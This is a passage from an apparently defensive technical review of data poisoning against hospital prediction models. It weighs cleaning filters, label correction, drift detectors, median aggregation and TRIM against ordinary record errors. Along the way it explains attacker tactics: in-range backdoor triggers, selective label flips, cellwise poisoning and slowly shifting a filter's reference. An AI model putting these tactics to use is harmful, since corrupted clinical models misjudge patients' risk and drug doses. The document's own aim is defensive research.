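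Staff or software may enter a placeholder such as 0 or 999 where no result exists, and a model will treat it as a measurement. The routine records analysed in *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* used 0 for unavailable laboratory results. They also contained glucose values such as 45, apparently meaning 4.5 mmol/L, and potassium values that seemed ten times too small.

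Error rates depend heavily on how the data reach the table. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from 84 papers published between 1978 and 2008. When somebody read medical records and copied the facts into a research database, 6.57% of the fields were wrong. The rate was 0.29% when one person typed in the data, and 0.14% when two people did so independently and a third settled the differences. *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* reports lower rates for copying from records, 1.04% to 2.57%, with formal training and continuous checks. None of these rates applies directly to a model that takes its data straight from electronic records, because nobody retypes those values, though wrong units and placeholders remain.

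Diagnosis codes are less reliable than typed numbers. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 studies that checked codes against a better source, usually the medical chart. In the middle half of the results, the codes identified between 44% and 91% of the patients who had a condition, and between 59% and 91% of the patients with a code had the condition. Sepsis codes are particularly poor at finding cases. They found fewer than 53% of the true cases in 10 of the 12 studies covered by *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis*, although they rarely labelled a patient with sepsis by mistake.

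An attacker who wanted a model to miss sepsis would relabel some sepsis patients as not having it, an error that hospitals already make. Suppose 1,000 patients in a table had sepsis and 500 of them were not coded for it. If the attacker removes the code from another 50, the table has 550 errors of the same kind, and the labels alone don't show which 50 were deliberate.

### How clinical cleaning finds errors

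Range checks catch only the largest mistakes. If a nurse records a six-year-old's weight in pounds in a kilogram column, 20 kg becomes 44, which is high for that age but possible. The child's weights at other visits, 19 and 21 kg, show that it is wrong.

The program growthcleanr, described by Daymont, Ross and colleagues (2017) in *Automated identification of implausible values in growth data*, converts each height or weight into a standard deviation score and compares it with a weighted moving average of the same child's other measurements. According to *A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data*, it also checks for specific mistakes, including pounds entered as kilograms, heights entered as weights, a child who shrinks by more than 3 cm, and values that stay identical from visit to visit, which suggest that somebody copied the old number instead of measuring again.

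Daymont and colleagues ran the program on 2,000,595 measurements from 280,610 patients at 46 primary care sites. It excluded 3.8% of weights and 4.5% of heights. On 400 measurements that physicians also judged, it found 97% of the implausible values and kept 90% of the plausible ones. The 90% figure probably understates its accuracy on ordinary data. If the program had wrongly rejected 10% of plausible values throughout the dataset, it would have excluded about a tenth of all measurements, so the 400 must have included an unusual number of difficult cases. The program also found 95% of simulated errors in weight and 98% in height.

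Laboratory tests often lack such a history, so Estiri, Klann and Murphy (2019), in *A clustering approach for detecting implausible observation values in electronic health records*, compared each result with other patients' results for the same test. They used about 720 million records from two Boston hospitals, covering 50 tests. Their program shuffles a test's results, splits them into batches of 500 to 10,000, and cubes the scaled values to exaggerate the extremes. It then sorts each batch into clusters of similar values and flags any value that is alone in its cluster.

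The method relies on errors being rare and scattered. In 39 of the 41 tests that had any implausible values, the best setting found more than 85% of them. For one test of troponin, a marker of heart damage, it found only 5%. That test had more than 39,000 implausible results, nearly all from one type of test at one hospital between 2001 and 2008. Estiri and colleagues suspect a difference in units, with 0.41 recorded as 41. So many identical mistakes form a cluster of their own, and the method classes them as normal.

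The evaluation also excluded errors within the normal range, because Estiri and colleagues defined an implausible result as one above a high threshold or below a low threshold for the test.

### What the same cleaning would catch of an attack

None of these studies tried to detect poison, so this paragraph is inference. The clustering method would have the same trouble with coordinated poison as with troponin. If an attacker writes a lactate of 20 mmol/L into 1% of the rows, a batch of 500 rows will contain about five copies. They will probably share a cluster, so the method will keep them all.

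Comparing a record with the patient's own history is more promising, because it could expose an in-range trigger. The backdoored record for patient 1 lists a weight of 70 kg. If the patient's other records list 82 kg, the false weight stands out even though 70 kg is common in the table. The false heart rate of 80 would be harder to find, since heart rates change within minutes. An attacker could also evade this check by choosing a trigger from fields that vary naturally, or by picking patients who already have the required weight.

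The check for repeated values might even help against the missing-field backdoor by Joe and colleagues, because filling gaps with earlier readings creates runs of identical values. But nurses also record the same temperature several hours in a row, so a hospital would first have to find out how long such runs normally are.

Correcting an error can be safer than trying to work out whether an attacker made it. Suppose the trigger is a glucose value in the wrong unit. A rule that converts such values removes the trigger from the training data, and from new records too if the hospital applies the same rule before each prediction. The poisoned rows keep their false outcomes, because these programs do not check outcomes, so the attack is reduced to ordinary label flipping.

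### Why most flagged rows would be innocent

Even a filter that flags poisoned records at a higher rate than miscoded records will mostly flag miscoded ones if there are many more of them. The figures below are invented.

| Type of row | Rows | Share flagged | Rows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 500 | 80% | 400 |
| Miscoded | 5,000 | 60% | 3,000 |
| Neither | 94,500 | 1% | 945 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 4,345 |

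Only 400 of the 4,345 flagged rows (9%) are poisoned. Making the filter more accurate on ordinary rows would hardly help, because even if it flagged none of the 94,500 ordinary rows, the poisoned share would rise only to 12%. For half of the flagged rows to be poisoned, the filter would also have to flag no more than 8% of the miscoded rows, which means telling miscoded rows from poisoned ones almost perfectly.

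How much this matters depends on what the hospital does with the flagged rows. If it deletes them all, 100 poisoned rows remain among 95,655, and the poisoning rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. That may be worth the loss of 945 sound rows. If the hospital wants to know whether somebody attacked it, staff must check all 4,345 flagged records. At ten minutes each, that is about 18 weeks of full-time work for one person. The first few dozen records will mostly contain typing errors, so the reviewer may well dismiss the first poisoned row as another one.

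Rules that identify known errors, such as unit-conversion errors and swapped fields, can shorten the list of flagged rows. If these rules remove 2,000 of the flagged miscoded rows, the poisoned share of the remaining flagged rows rises to 17%.

The 80% in the example is also optimistic. If an adaptive attacker's rows look ordinary and the filter flags only 1% of them, only 5 of the 3,950 flagged rows are poisoned, and deleting all 3,950 slightly raises the poisoning rate.

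### Errors spread over cells

The example assumes that 5% of rows contain an error. If instead 5% of the individual cells are wrong, most rows may be affected. When each of d cells has the same chance ε of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of rows with at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)^d

With ε = 5% and the 17 measurements used for MIMIC-III, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. The next table applies the formula to three of the error rates that Garza and colleagues found. The last column assumes 350 readings per patient, roughly the number of filled cells in the 48-hour grid.

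| How the data entered the table | Fields wrong | Rows with an error, 17 fields | Rows with an error, 350 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people typed them | 0.14% | 2% | 39% |
| One person typed them | 0.29% | 5% | 64% |
| Somebody copied them from records | 6.57% | 69% | Nearly 100% |

Real errors tend to occur together, for example when a clerk enters a whole form one line too low, so the true shares are probably smaller.

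Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009), in *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data*, showed why errors scattered across cells defeat standard robust statistics. Those methods rely on a majority of clean rows and give the others little or no weight. Clean rows become a minority at 14 columns if 5% of cells are wrong, and at 69 columns if 1% are. Combining columns spreads the errors further. In a small simulation with two columns, each about 30% contaminated, any weighted sum of the two was wrong whenever either value was, so only 49% of the sums were clean and even their median was misleading.

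An attacker could exploit this by changing one cell in every row. If the changes are spread evenly across 17 columns, they alter only about 6% of each column but affect every row. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) shows that this is enough to ruin any estimate of the data's centre that rotates with the data when the axes are rotated. Many standard robust methods have that property. The attack would need wide access to the database, but a defence that limits the number of poisoned rows would not protect against it.

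The obvious response is to judge cells instead of rows. Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche (2016), in *Detecting Deviating Data Cells*, do this as follows:

1. Standardise each column with estimates that resist outliers, and set aside any cell more than 2.576 units from the centre. About 1% of clean values lie that far out.
2. Find pairs of columns with a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.
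3. Predict every cell from the remaining cells in its row, using only the columns that correlate with its own.
4. Flag a cell if it differs too much from its prediction, and replace it with the predicted value.
5. Flag the whole row if too many of its cells fit badly.

The method works with two columns at a time because a pair of values is much more likely to be clean than a complete row. If 5% of cells are wrong, 90% of pairs contain no error, but only 42% of rows do. The method therefore doesn't need most rows to be clean.

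In a list of cars, the method flagged one with a recorded time of zero seconds to reach 62 miles per hour. It also flagged values that were ordinary in themselves but did not fit the rest of the row. The backdoored version of patient 1, with a normal heart rate and a lactate of 6.1, is the second kind of error. Suppose the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8 and the patient's lactate is 2 standard deviations above average. A simple prediction puts the heart rate 1.6 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of 0.6. If the recorded heart rate is 0.2 standard deviations below average, it misses the prediction by three times the typical error, so the method would flag it and replace it with a high value, removing the trigger from that row.

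However, the method would not use the pair if the correlation were below 0.5, and the correlation may well be that weak in real patients. The method would also remove a correct heart rate from a real patient on beta-blockers. If only two columns are related, it can't tell which of the two values is wrong.

The method also skips columns with only a few distinct values, which in clinical tables include sex, admission type, diagnosis codes and the outcome itself. It would therefore miss flipped labels and triggers made of categories. Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche left such columns to future research. They placed the errors in their simulations at random, and nobody seems to have tested the method against poison. Hubert and colleagues expect some related estimators, which also depend on correlations between pairs of columns, to do worse when an adversary places the errors.

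### Random label errors and chosen ones

Wrong outcomes need different methods, because every measurement in the row may be correct. It also matters a great deal whether the errors are random. If every label has the same chance q of being flipped, a patient whose true risk of death is p appears in the data to have a risk of

q + (1 − 2q)p

With q = 10%, a 5% risk looks like 14% and a 40% risk looks like 42%. A model trained on enough such data would overestimate low risks but would still rank the patients correctly. An attacker flips labels selectively, and can make the sickest group look safer than a healthier one by relabelling deaths as survivals only among patients with a high lactate.

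In the invented table from the first section, flipping patient 4's outcome cut the slope linking lactate to death from 0.19 to 0.07. Flipping one of the five usable outcomes at random would cut it only to 0.11 on average. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which deliberately chosen flips harmed even classifiers trained to tolerate wrong labels.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, tested a defence against label flips chosen by an attacker. The attacker tries every flip, keeps the one that causes the most error, and repeats. The defender finds each row's k nearest neighbours and gives the row their most common label if that label's share is at least a threshold η. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error of a linear classifier rose by a factor of 2.8 on a breast cancer table, 6.0 on handwritten digits and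 4.5 on spam. With the defence, the error on the cancer and spam data was close to its level without flipped labels.

The cancer result is one of the few tests of a poisoning defence on medical data, but the table is small and tidy. It has 569 tumours, 37% of them malignant, with 30 numerical measurements of cell nuclei for each. The defender also chose k using 100 rows known to be clean, and the training set itself had only 100 rows.

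The defence would be risky for a rare outcome. Paudice and colleagues set the threshold η to 0.5 in their main experiment. With two classes, the most common label always makes up at least half of the neighbours' labels, so every row receives its neighbours' majority label, whatever its own label was. In a group of patients who each have a 30% risk of death, and whose neighbours have the same risk, the chance that six or more of a patient's 11 neighbours died is about 8%. The defence would rewrite about 92% of the deaths in this group as survivals, so the group's recorded death rate would fall from 30% to about 8%. Paudice and colleagues expected wrong corrections to affect both classes about equally, which is plausible for their data but not for intensive care.

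*Confident Learning* (2019) describes a method that works with any type of model and takes account of how common each outcome is. The defender trains on part of the data, predicts the rest, and repeats until every row has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. The threshold for each class is the average predicted probability of that class among the rows labelled with it. If patients recorded as dead have an average predicted risk of death of 60%, a recorded survivor with a risk of 80% is probably mislabelled. The flipped version of patient 4 might well fail this test, but so might a correctly labelled patient who died unexpectedly after a routine operation.

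The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the patient's true class. Attackers break this assumption when they choose which patients to mislabel. If they relabel most of the deaths in a small group as survivals, the model learns that patients in this group survive, and the few deaths still labelled correctly look like mistakes. Nearest-neighbour correction would go further and relabel those deaths too, completing the attack. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that defending against coordinated poisoned rows would need more advanced methods.

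Backdoors cause a similar problem. Poisoned rows occur in every part of the data, so the model that predicts a held-out row has already learned the trigger from the other poisoned rows. It will predict survival for the backdoored version of patient 1, which matches the false label.

Newer methods for finding wrong labels also mostly target accidental errors. Pickler (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many designs on images and tables. The method that did best in most cases averaged the model's predictions on its own training rows and measured how far the recorded label scored below the leading alternative. The benchmark gave every method the true error rate, which a hospital would not know. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) includes two medical datasets with real errors, which arose as experts revised their interpretations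 of genetic variants. Neither evaluation tests labels falsified to evade the detector.

### Watching accuracy instead of rows

In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015) deliberately attacked six learning algorithms on five healthcare datasets. They added generated rows, either to push predictions towards one class or to cause errors in general. The attack could work with only summary statistics of the training data and, less effectively, without them. Their defence monitors several measures of accuracy for unexpected changes.

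A defence can check a model's accuracy without judging individual rows, but this doesn't separate poison from mistakes. A laboratory that starts reporting in a new unit can reduce accuracy just as an attack can, so somebody would still have to find the cause of each alarm. Like other accuracy checks, the defence would probably miss a backdoor.

### Losing rare patients

Filters can also delete correct records of unusual people. *An EHR-based framework for modeling growth curves and constructing growth centile charts* concerns children with genetic disorders, some of whom are exceptionally tall or short. The researchers cleaned the heights with growthcleanr and then with a statistical model of growth. When they reviewed the exclusions by hand, they found and restored the data of three patients that the cleaning had removed because of their extreme heights. Two had Marfan syndrome, which often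 makes people very tall, and one had Prader-Willi syndrome.

Three patients is a small number, but the researchers were looking for rare disorders and knew the diagnoses. A team building a general model would have less reason to check. Suppose a disease affects 10 of 100,000 patients, and their laboratory values are so unusual that a filter flags them as often as the miscoded rows in the earlier example. The filter would remove six of the ten. The model's overall accuracy would hardly change, even if its predictions for such patients became useless.

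Small groups may lose a disproportionate share of their records even when no rare disease is involved. Daymont and colleagues found that the proportion of excluded measurements varied widely between clinics. Some of that variation presumably reflects careless recording, but a hospital that deletes whole rows for such errors would still keep fewer patients from the clinics where errors are common.

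Removing single cells does less harm than deleting rows. If a child's height is implausible, removing only that value keeps the other measurements and the outcome in the data. Some flagged rows can't be explained by a wrong unit or a swapped field. Before deleting any of these, the hospital can count how many come from each diagnosis, clinic and age group, and review the small groups by hand. An attacker who knows this policy could hide poison among patients with a rare diagnosis, but would then have few rows to work with.

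## What happens when the data shift over time or between hospitals?

Correct records can look suspicious because they come from a later year or another hospital. A defence that flags unusual rows needs a reference for what is usual, which may be a set of checked rows or the bulk of the training data. Either reference goes out of date when a hospital's tests, software or patients change.

According to Cinà and colleagues, only a few methods for cleaning training data need a separate set of clean rows, while backdoor detectors vary in what they need. But researchers often supply such a set, as in the earlier tests of Fine-Pruning and outlier filters. Checking one takes effort, so a hospital that had done it would probably reuse the set for years.

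### Rejecting rows that lower accuracy

Reject on Negative Impact, a defence from 2008, shows clearly how this can go wrong. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, designed it to decide whether a spam filter should learn from a new message Q:

1. Draw 20 messages (T) at random from the existing training pool, and another 50 (V) for testing.
2. Train one model on T and a second on T plus Q.
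3. Count how many more messages in V the second model gets wrong.
4. Repeat with four more random draws and average the results.
5. Reject Q if the average increase in errors is too large.

In symbols, with e(T, V) for the number of errors on V after training on T, the impact of Q is

(1/5) Σ [e(T_i ∪ {Q}, V_i) − e(T_i, V_i)]

where i runs over the five draws. T is small so that a single message can make a measurable difference.

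Nelson and colleagues tested the defence on spam messages containing many ordinary words, which cause a filter to treat those words as signs of spam. Each attack message caused the model to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, out of about 25 in V. For ordinary spam messages, the average increase was at most 4.4. A threshold between these two values caught every attack message and wrongly rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

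The defence failed against messages designed to block one particular future e-mail, because V might contain nothing similar. It would miss a backdoor for the same reason. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) reports that the method also missed most poisoned samples with a small effect on accuracy, and that a good threshold was hard to choose.

Cinà and colleagues list Reject on Negative Impact among the methods that need no clean validation set, since its training set T and validation set V both come from the ordinary training pool. But because the pool then serves as the reference, it has to be mostly free of poison, and correct new rows have to resemble it.

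Suppose a hospital's laboratory switches from reporting lactate in mmol/L to mg/dL. The new values are correct, but about nine times as large. A very simple model predicts death if a patient's lactate is above the midpoint between the average for survivors and the average for patients who died.

In this invented example, all values are in mmol/L. T contains four survivors, with values of 1, 1, 2 and 2, and two patients who died, with values of 5 and 6. V contains four survivors, all with values below 2.5, and four patients who died, with values of 4, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.

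| Row added to T | Recorded lactate | Survivors' average | Cut-off | Errors among the 8 patients in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Patient 4, label flipped to "survived" | 7.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Genuine survivor, new unit | 13.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 2 |

If the hospital rejects rows that cause more than one extra error, it keeps the poisoned row and rejects the genuine one. It would probably also reject most survivors recorded in the new unit, so the model would be trained mainly on old data. That model would predict death for almost every new patient, because even a healthy lactate of 1 mmol/L now appears as 9.

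Rare outcomes are also a problem. If 11.5% of patients die, a random set of 20 patients includes about two deaths on average, and 9% of such sets include none. A larger T would help, but each row would then have less effect on the model.

### Changes that hospitals have been through

The Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-III data replaced its record system in 2008. The new software stored every measurement under a different code, so heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect on models that predict death in intensive care. The public database hides the year of each stay, so the researchers got permission to use the years.

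They studied 21,877 stays, using 181 laboratory and bedside measurements from the first 24 hours of each. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. They also tried a version in which clinical experts had grouped the 181 measurements into 68 categories and converted them to common units. Heart rate, for example, was one category whichever code it was recorded under. The table shows the largest fall in the area under the ROC curve from its level in the first test year.

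| Model | Largest fall, original items | Largest fall, grouped items |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network designed for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With the original items, performance fell sharply after the switch. Most models did not recover quickly, even though each year's training data included more records from the new system. GRU-D began to recover after about two years.

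A defence that used the original items would have had at least as much trouble. The new columns would all be empty in a reference set from 2007, and the old columns would be empty in a row from 2009. An outlier filter that examined the missingness mask would therefore flag almost every new patient. Using the experts' 68 categories instead would remove most of this difference, so the grouping should help the defence as well as the model.

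Most research on MIMIC-III ignores time. When Nestor and colleagues shuffled the years together, the random forest scored 0.82 on the original items, compared with an average of 0.76 when it was tested on later years. Tests of poisoning defences on shuffled data probably underestimate false alarms in the same way. A fairer test would tune the defence on records from the old system and count how many genuine records from the new one it flags. This would not require the hidden dates, because the item codes show which system produced each record.

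On 1 October 2015, hospitals across the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10), and the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to about 70,000. For example, the code for sepsis with an unspecified organism changed from 995.91 to A41.9. Many old codes have no single equivalent, so conversion can't fully undo the change. MIMIC-IV has records from before and after the switch, so researchers could use it to test how defences handle the change.

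Other shifts are slower. Nestor and colleagues cite a study of models that predicted kidney injury over nine years. Overall performance held up fairly well, but the predicted risks became less accurate. A defence that monitors only how well a model ranks patients might miss this kind of shift, or an attack that imitates it.

### Updating the reference lets an attacker move it

The obvious remedy is to keep updating the reference, but an attacker may then be able to move it gradually. Suppose a filter accepts a value if it lies within r standard deviations of last month's average, then recalculates the average from the accepted rows. An attacker contributes a share p of each month's rows and places them right at the upper limit. As long as the filter still accepts nearly all the genuine rows, the average settles at about

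p × r / (1 − p)

standard deviations above its true value. With r = 3 and p = 5%, that is only 0.16, because the genuine rows keep pulling the average back.

Small groups are much less safe. If the attacker writes 40% of the rows for one small clinic, and the filter judges that clinic separately, the average soon moves so far that the filter starts to reject genuine rows. The average then moves faster. If the genuine values follow a bell curve, the filter will accept fewer than 1 in 100 of them by the eighth month. If the clinic is small enough, this can happen with less than 1% of the whole table poisoned.

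A filter that never updates would prevent this, but it would also keep rejecting the hospital's new lactate values. The hospital could check a new reference set after each major change. But it would have no reliable reference until that set was ready, and an attacker who knew the date of the change could attack during that period.

### Tests of false drift

In research on continuous data streams, a change in the data is called concept drift. Many drift detectors monitor a model's errors. At a first warning, the system starts saving recent rows, and if the errors keep rising, it replaces the model with one trained on those rows. An attacker who causes a false alarm can therefore make the system discard a good model and train a new one on poisoned data.

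Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker inserts separate corrupted rows, which mainly interfere with the model's response to a real change in the data. In the second, the attacker inserts a group of rows that follow a consistent false pattern, which can look like a real change. They argue that existing drift detectors cannot tell real drift from planted drift because they measure only how much the data have changed.

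Their own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent rows. It signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction error changes from one batch of rows to the next. To resist poisoning, it limits the influence of extreme rows during training and can ignore individual fields that look corrupted.

The new detector ranked first against five existing detectors on all 12 data streams in two experiments. The streams included particle physics, network intrusion and sensor readings. In one experiment, between 5% and 25% of the rows had a random wrong label. In the other, the streams contained between 10 and 100 inserted false patterns of 250 rows each. With enough false patterns, models paired with the other detectors did worse than random guessing.

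It is doubtful whether this would carry over to a hospital. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes more common over time, whereas attacks are intermittent and affect few rows. But a rare-disease clinic joining the database may also contribute few rows, and an attacker can persist for years. The attacks they tested were not designed to evade the new detector, and none shifted the data gradually. Their streams had 1 million to 9.6 million rows, but the MIMIC-III mortality data have about 160 patients a month, so a batch of 100 would take almost three weeks to collect.

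A more recent test suggests that drift alarms are a poor sign of poisoning. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) trained five kinds of model on a stream of network traffic and counted the alarms from a sensitive drift detector.

| Model and attack | Alarms with no poison | Alarms at 40% poisoning | Alarms at 100% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree, flipped labels | 13 | 13 | 10 |
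| Leveraging Bagging, added noise | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Adaptive Random Forest, added noise | 13 | 0 | 4 |

The number of alarms was not consistently related to the amount of poison. Nwokoye and colleagues also report that alarms almost never coincided with a poisoned row, but this result is hard to interpret because they found no matches for flipped labels, even when every training label was flipped. They may have counted alarms and poison on different data. They did not repeat the runs, and they warn against treating an alarm as proof of an attack.

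*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common detectors also miss drift that follows certain patterns.

Some defenders retrain on the rows that have drifted most, which can let attackers get poisoned rows into the training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, planted backdoors in malware classifiers this way, but with some detectors, adding more poison made the attack less successful. A hospital that updated its model with its most unfamiliar patients would take a similar risk.

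### When one hospital differs from the others

Pooling records from several hospitals raises the same problem. Nestor and colleagues note that earlier researchers used the 2008 switch as a stand-in for moving a model between hospitals. If a defender compares every row with the pooled data, a small hospital with different software will look anomalous, but judging each hospital only against its own records lets a malicious hospital define what is normal for itself.

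In federated learning, hospitals keep their records and share only model updates, which a central server combines. If the server averages the updates, a single hospital can change the result by any amount. Robust aggregation limits this, for example by taking the median of each value across hospitals instead of the mean.

Suppose five hospitals each estimate how steeply the log-odds of death rise with lactate. Four are honest, and an attacker controls the fifth. The table uses invented slopes to show how far the attacker can move the median.

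| Slopes from the honest hospitals | Median if the attacker sends a very low value | Median if the attacker sends a very high value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The median protects best when the hospitals have similar patients and record them in similar ways, because an attacker can hardly change the result when the honest hospitals agree. If they differ widely, the attacker can double the result without sending anything outside the range of the honest hospitals' values.

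The median can also harm an honest hospital that is unusual. The liver clears lactate from the blood, so patients at a liver centre may have raised levels without being close to death. If the centre's slope is 0.05 and the other four hospitals have the slopes in the first row of the table, the median is 0.30, which is six times too steep for the centre's patients. An attacker could also send 0.05, and the server could not tell from the numbers alone whether the hospital was malicious or just unusual. As a compromise, the hospitals can share most of the model while each fits a few parts, such as the lactate slope, to its own patients. A malicious hospital could then corrupt only its own version of those parts.

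### Separating a shift from an attack

None of these studies tested how well a hospital could tell the two apart using evidence from outside the table, so the following is inference.

A dated log of changes to software, tests and codes is probably the most useful evidence. If lactate values jump on the day the laboratory changes its unit, the hospital can use the log to explain the jump. Rows recorded after that date could still be poisoned, since an attacker could start on the same day. The hospital should therefore reverse the documented change and run the filter again. In the earlier example, dividing 13.5 by nine gives 1.5, after which the genuine survivor causes no errors but Patient 4's flipped row still causes one.

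The number of sites affected is weaker evidence of whether a shift is poisoning. The new diagnosis codes reached every US hospital on the same day, which no single insider could have arranged. But a compromised vendor could also affect many hospitals at once, and a harmless change, such as a new laboratory machine, may affect only one.

The hospital can also check fields that should not have changed. A new lactate test should leave heart rate, blood pressure and the death rate as they were, and patients with higher lactate should still die more often. If deaths fall only among patients with high lactate, while their other measurements look as bad as before, somebody may have flipped their recorded outcomes. But a better treatment for those patients would produce the same pattern. The hospital could distinguish the two by comparing the recorded outcomes with a separate source, such as a death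 register.

Clinicians may know about a new treatment, a new clinic or a change in referrals that nobody logged. They are less likely to find poisoned rows by reading records at random. If 1% of the rows recorded after a change are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a trigger that uses in-range values would look normal to a clinician. It is more useful for them to review the rows that still look odd after the hospital has reversed the effect of every documented change on the data.

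## Can a model be fitted so that poisoned rows matter less?

Robust fitting limits the effect of badly fitting rows during training, whereas outlier filters delete rows before training starts. A hospital can use robust fitting without knowing which rows an attacker wrote, which it may not find out even by reviewing odd rows by hand.

According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, both approaches assume that effective poison looks unusual. Robust regression measures how unusual a row is by the gap between its recorded outcome and the model's prediction. Most of the research concerns models that predict a number, such as a drug dose.

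### Keeping the rows that fit best

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a method called TRIM. Suppose a table has N rows, and the defender believes that n of them are genuine. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Pick n rows at random and fit a regression to them.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome for all N rows, and calculate each row's error.
3. Keep the n rows with the smallest errors and fit the regression again.
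4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total error stops changing.

In symbols, TRIM tries to find

min over θ and I of L(D_I, θ), with |I| = n

where θ is the model, I is the set of rows to keep, D_I is the data in those rows, and L is the mean squared error plus, in some types of regression, a penalty on large coefficients.

The invented table below lists weekly doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The attacker has added row F, which lists 5 mg for a patient who would need about 35 mg. The defender expects one poisoned row, so n is 5, and the random start leaves out row A.

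| Row | Weight (kg) | Dose (mg/week) | Error in round 1 | Error in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 21 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 60 | 24 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| C | 70 | 31 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| D | 80 | 34 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| E | 90 | 40 | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| F, poisoned | 80 | 5 | 22.9 | 29.8 |

In round 1, the line fitted to rows B to F rises by 2.8 mg for every 10 kg of body weight. Row F has the largest error, so TRIM drops it and brings back row A. In round 2, the line fitted to rows A to E rises by 4.8 mg per 10 kg. Row F now fits worse, so the selection stays the same and TRIM stops. An ordinary regression on all six rows would have given 2.5 mg per 10 kg.

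Jagielski and colleagues proved that TRIM always stops, although it may not stop at the best selection of rows. They also proved that, for the best selection, if there are α poisoned rows for every genuine one, the model's mean squared error on some set of (1 − α)n genuine rows is at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of a model trained without poison.

With 20 poisoned rows for every 100 genuine ones, that factor is 1.25, but the guarantee covers only 80 of the 100 genuine rows. The errors on the other 20 could be much larger. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the 80 should be representative of the 100, but that may not be true if the other 20 are patients with unusual needs.

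### Attacks on a warfarin model

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three tables, which covered warfarin doses for 5,700 patients, loan interest rates, and house prices. They used 1,400 rows from each and poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. After they converted categories to zeros and ones, the warfarin table had 167 columns, including columns for two genes that affect the dose. They kept only patients whose clotting time was normal for someone on the drug.

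Their strongest attack starts by copying randomly chosen genuine rows and changing each outcome, usually to the top or bottom of its range. It then adjusts the measurements, and usually the outcomes too, in small steps that increase the model's error. A faster attack draws new rows with the same averages and correlations as the genuine data, then moves every value to one end of its range.

With LASSO, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, the strongest attack at a poisoning rate of 20% changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. At 8%, the predicted dose still changed by 75% for half of the patients. On the warfarin table, attackers who had only similar data did about as much damage as those who had the real training data.

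TRIM kept the error within 1% of its unpoisoned level on all three datasets. The next table compares TRIM with other methods on house prices, using ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

| Defence | Error as a multiple of the unpoisoned error |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Huber regression | 198 |
| Reject on Negative Impact | 71 |
| RANSAC | 4.7 |
| TRIM | About 1 |

RANSAC fits models to random subsets of the rows and rejects a model if too many other rows fit it badly. Huber regression penalises small errors by their square but large errors only by their size. Jagielski and colleagues also tried a 2013 method with strong mathematical guarantees, and in one case it increased the error 63,087 times compared with no defence. That method assumes the columns are uncorrelated, which isn't true of clinical tables.

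The comparison favoured TRIM because Jagielski and colleagues gave it the true number of poisoned rows and designed their attacks to damage a regression with no defence. Their analysis shows that each step of the strongest attack moves the poisoned outcome further from the original regression line. The attack therefore produces rows with large errors, which TRIM removes. An attacker adapting to TRIM would avoid such errors.

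### Estimating how much poison there is

A hospital wouldn't know how many rows are poisoned, or whether any are. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) measured the effect of guessing the poisoning rate wrong. They poisoned the same three tables at 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Guesses that were too low left poisoned rows in the data, while guesses that were too high removed useful genuine rows. Both increased the error on separate test data.

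iTrim, their improved version of TRIM, estimates the poisoning rate from the training error. It runs TRIM with a series of increasing guesses and records the error on the rows kept each time. On the warfarin data, this error fell steeply until the guess reached the true rate of 4%, then almost levelled off. To find this bend, iTrim chooses the first guess that lowers the error by less than 0.001 from the previous guess, with all outcomes scaled from 0 to 1.

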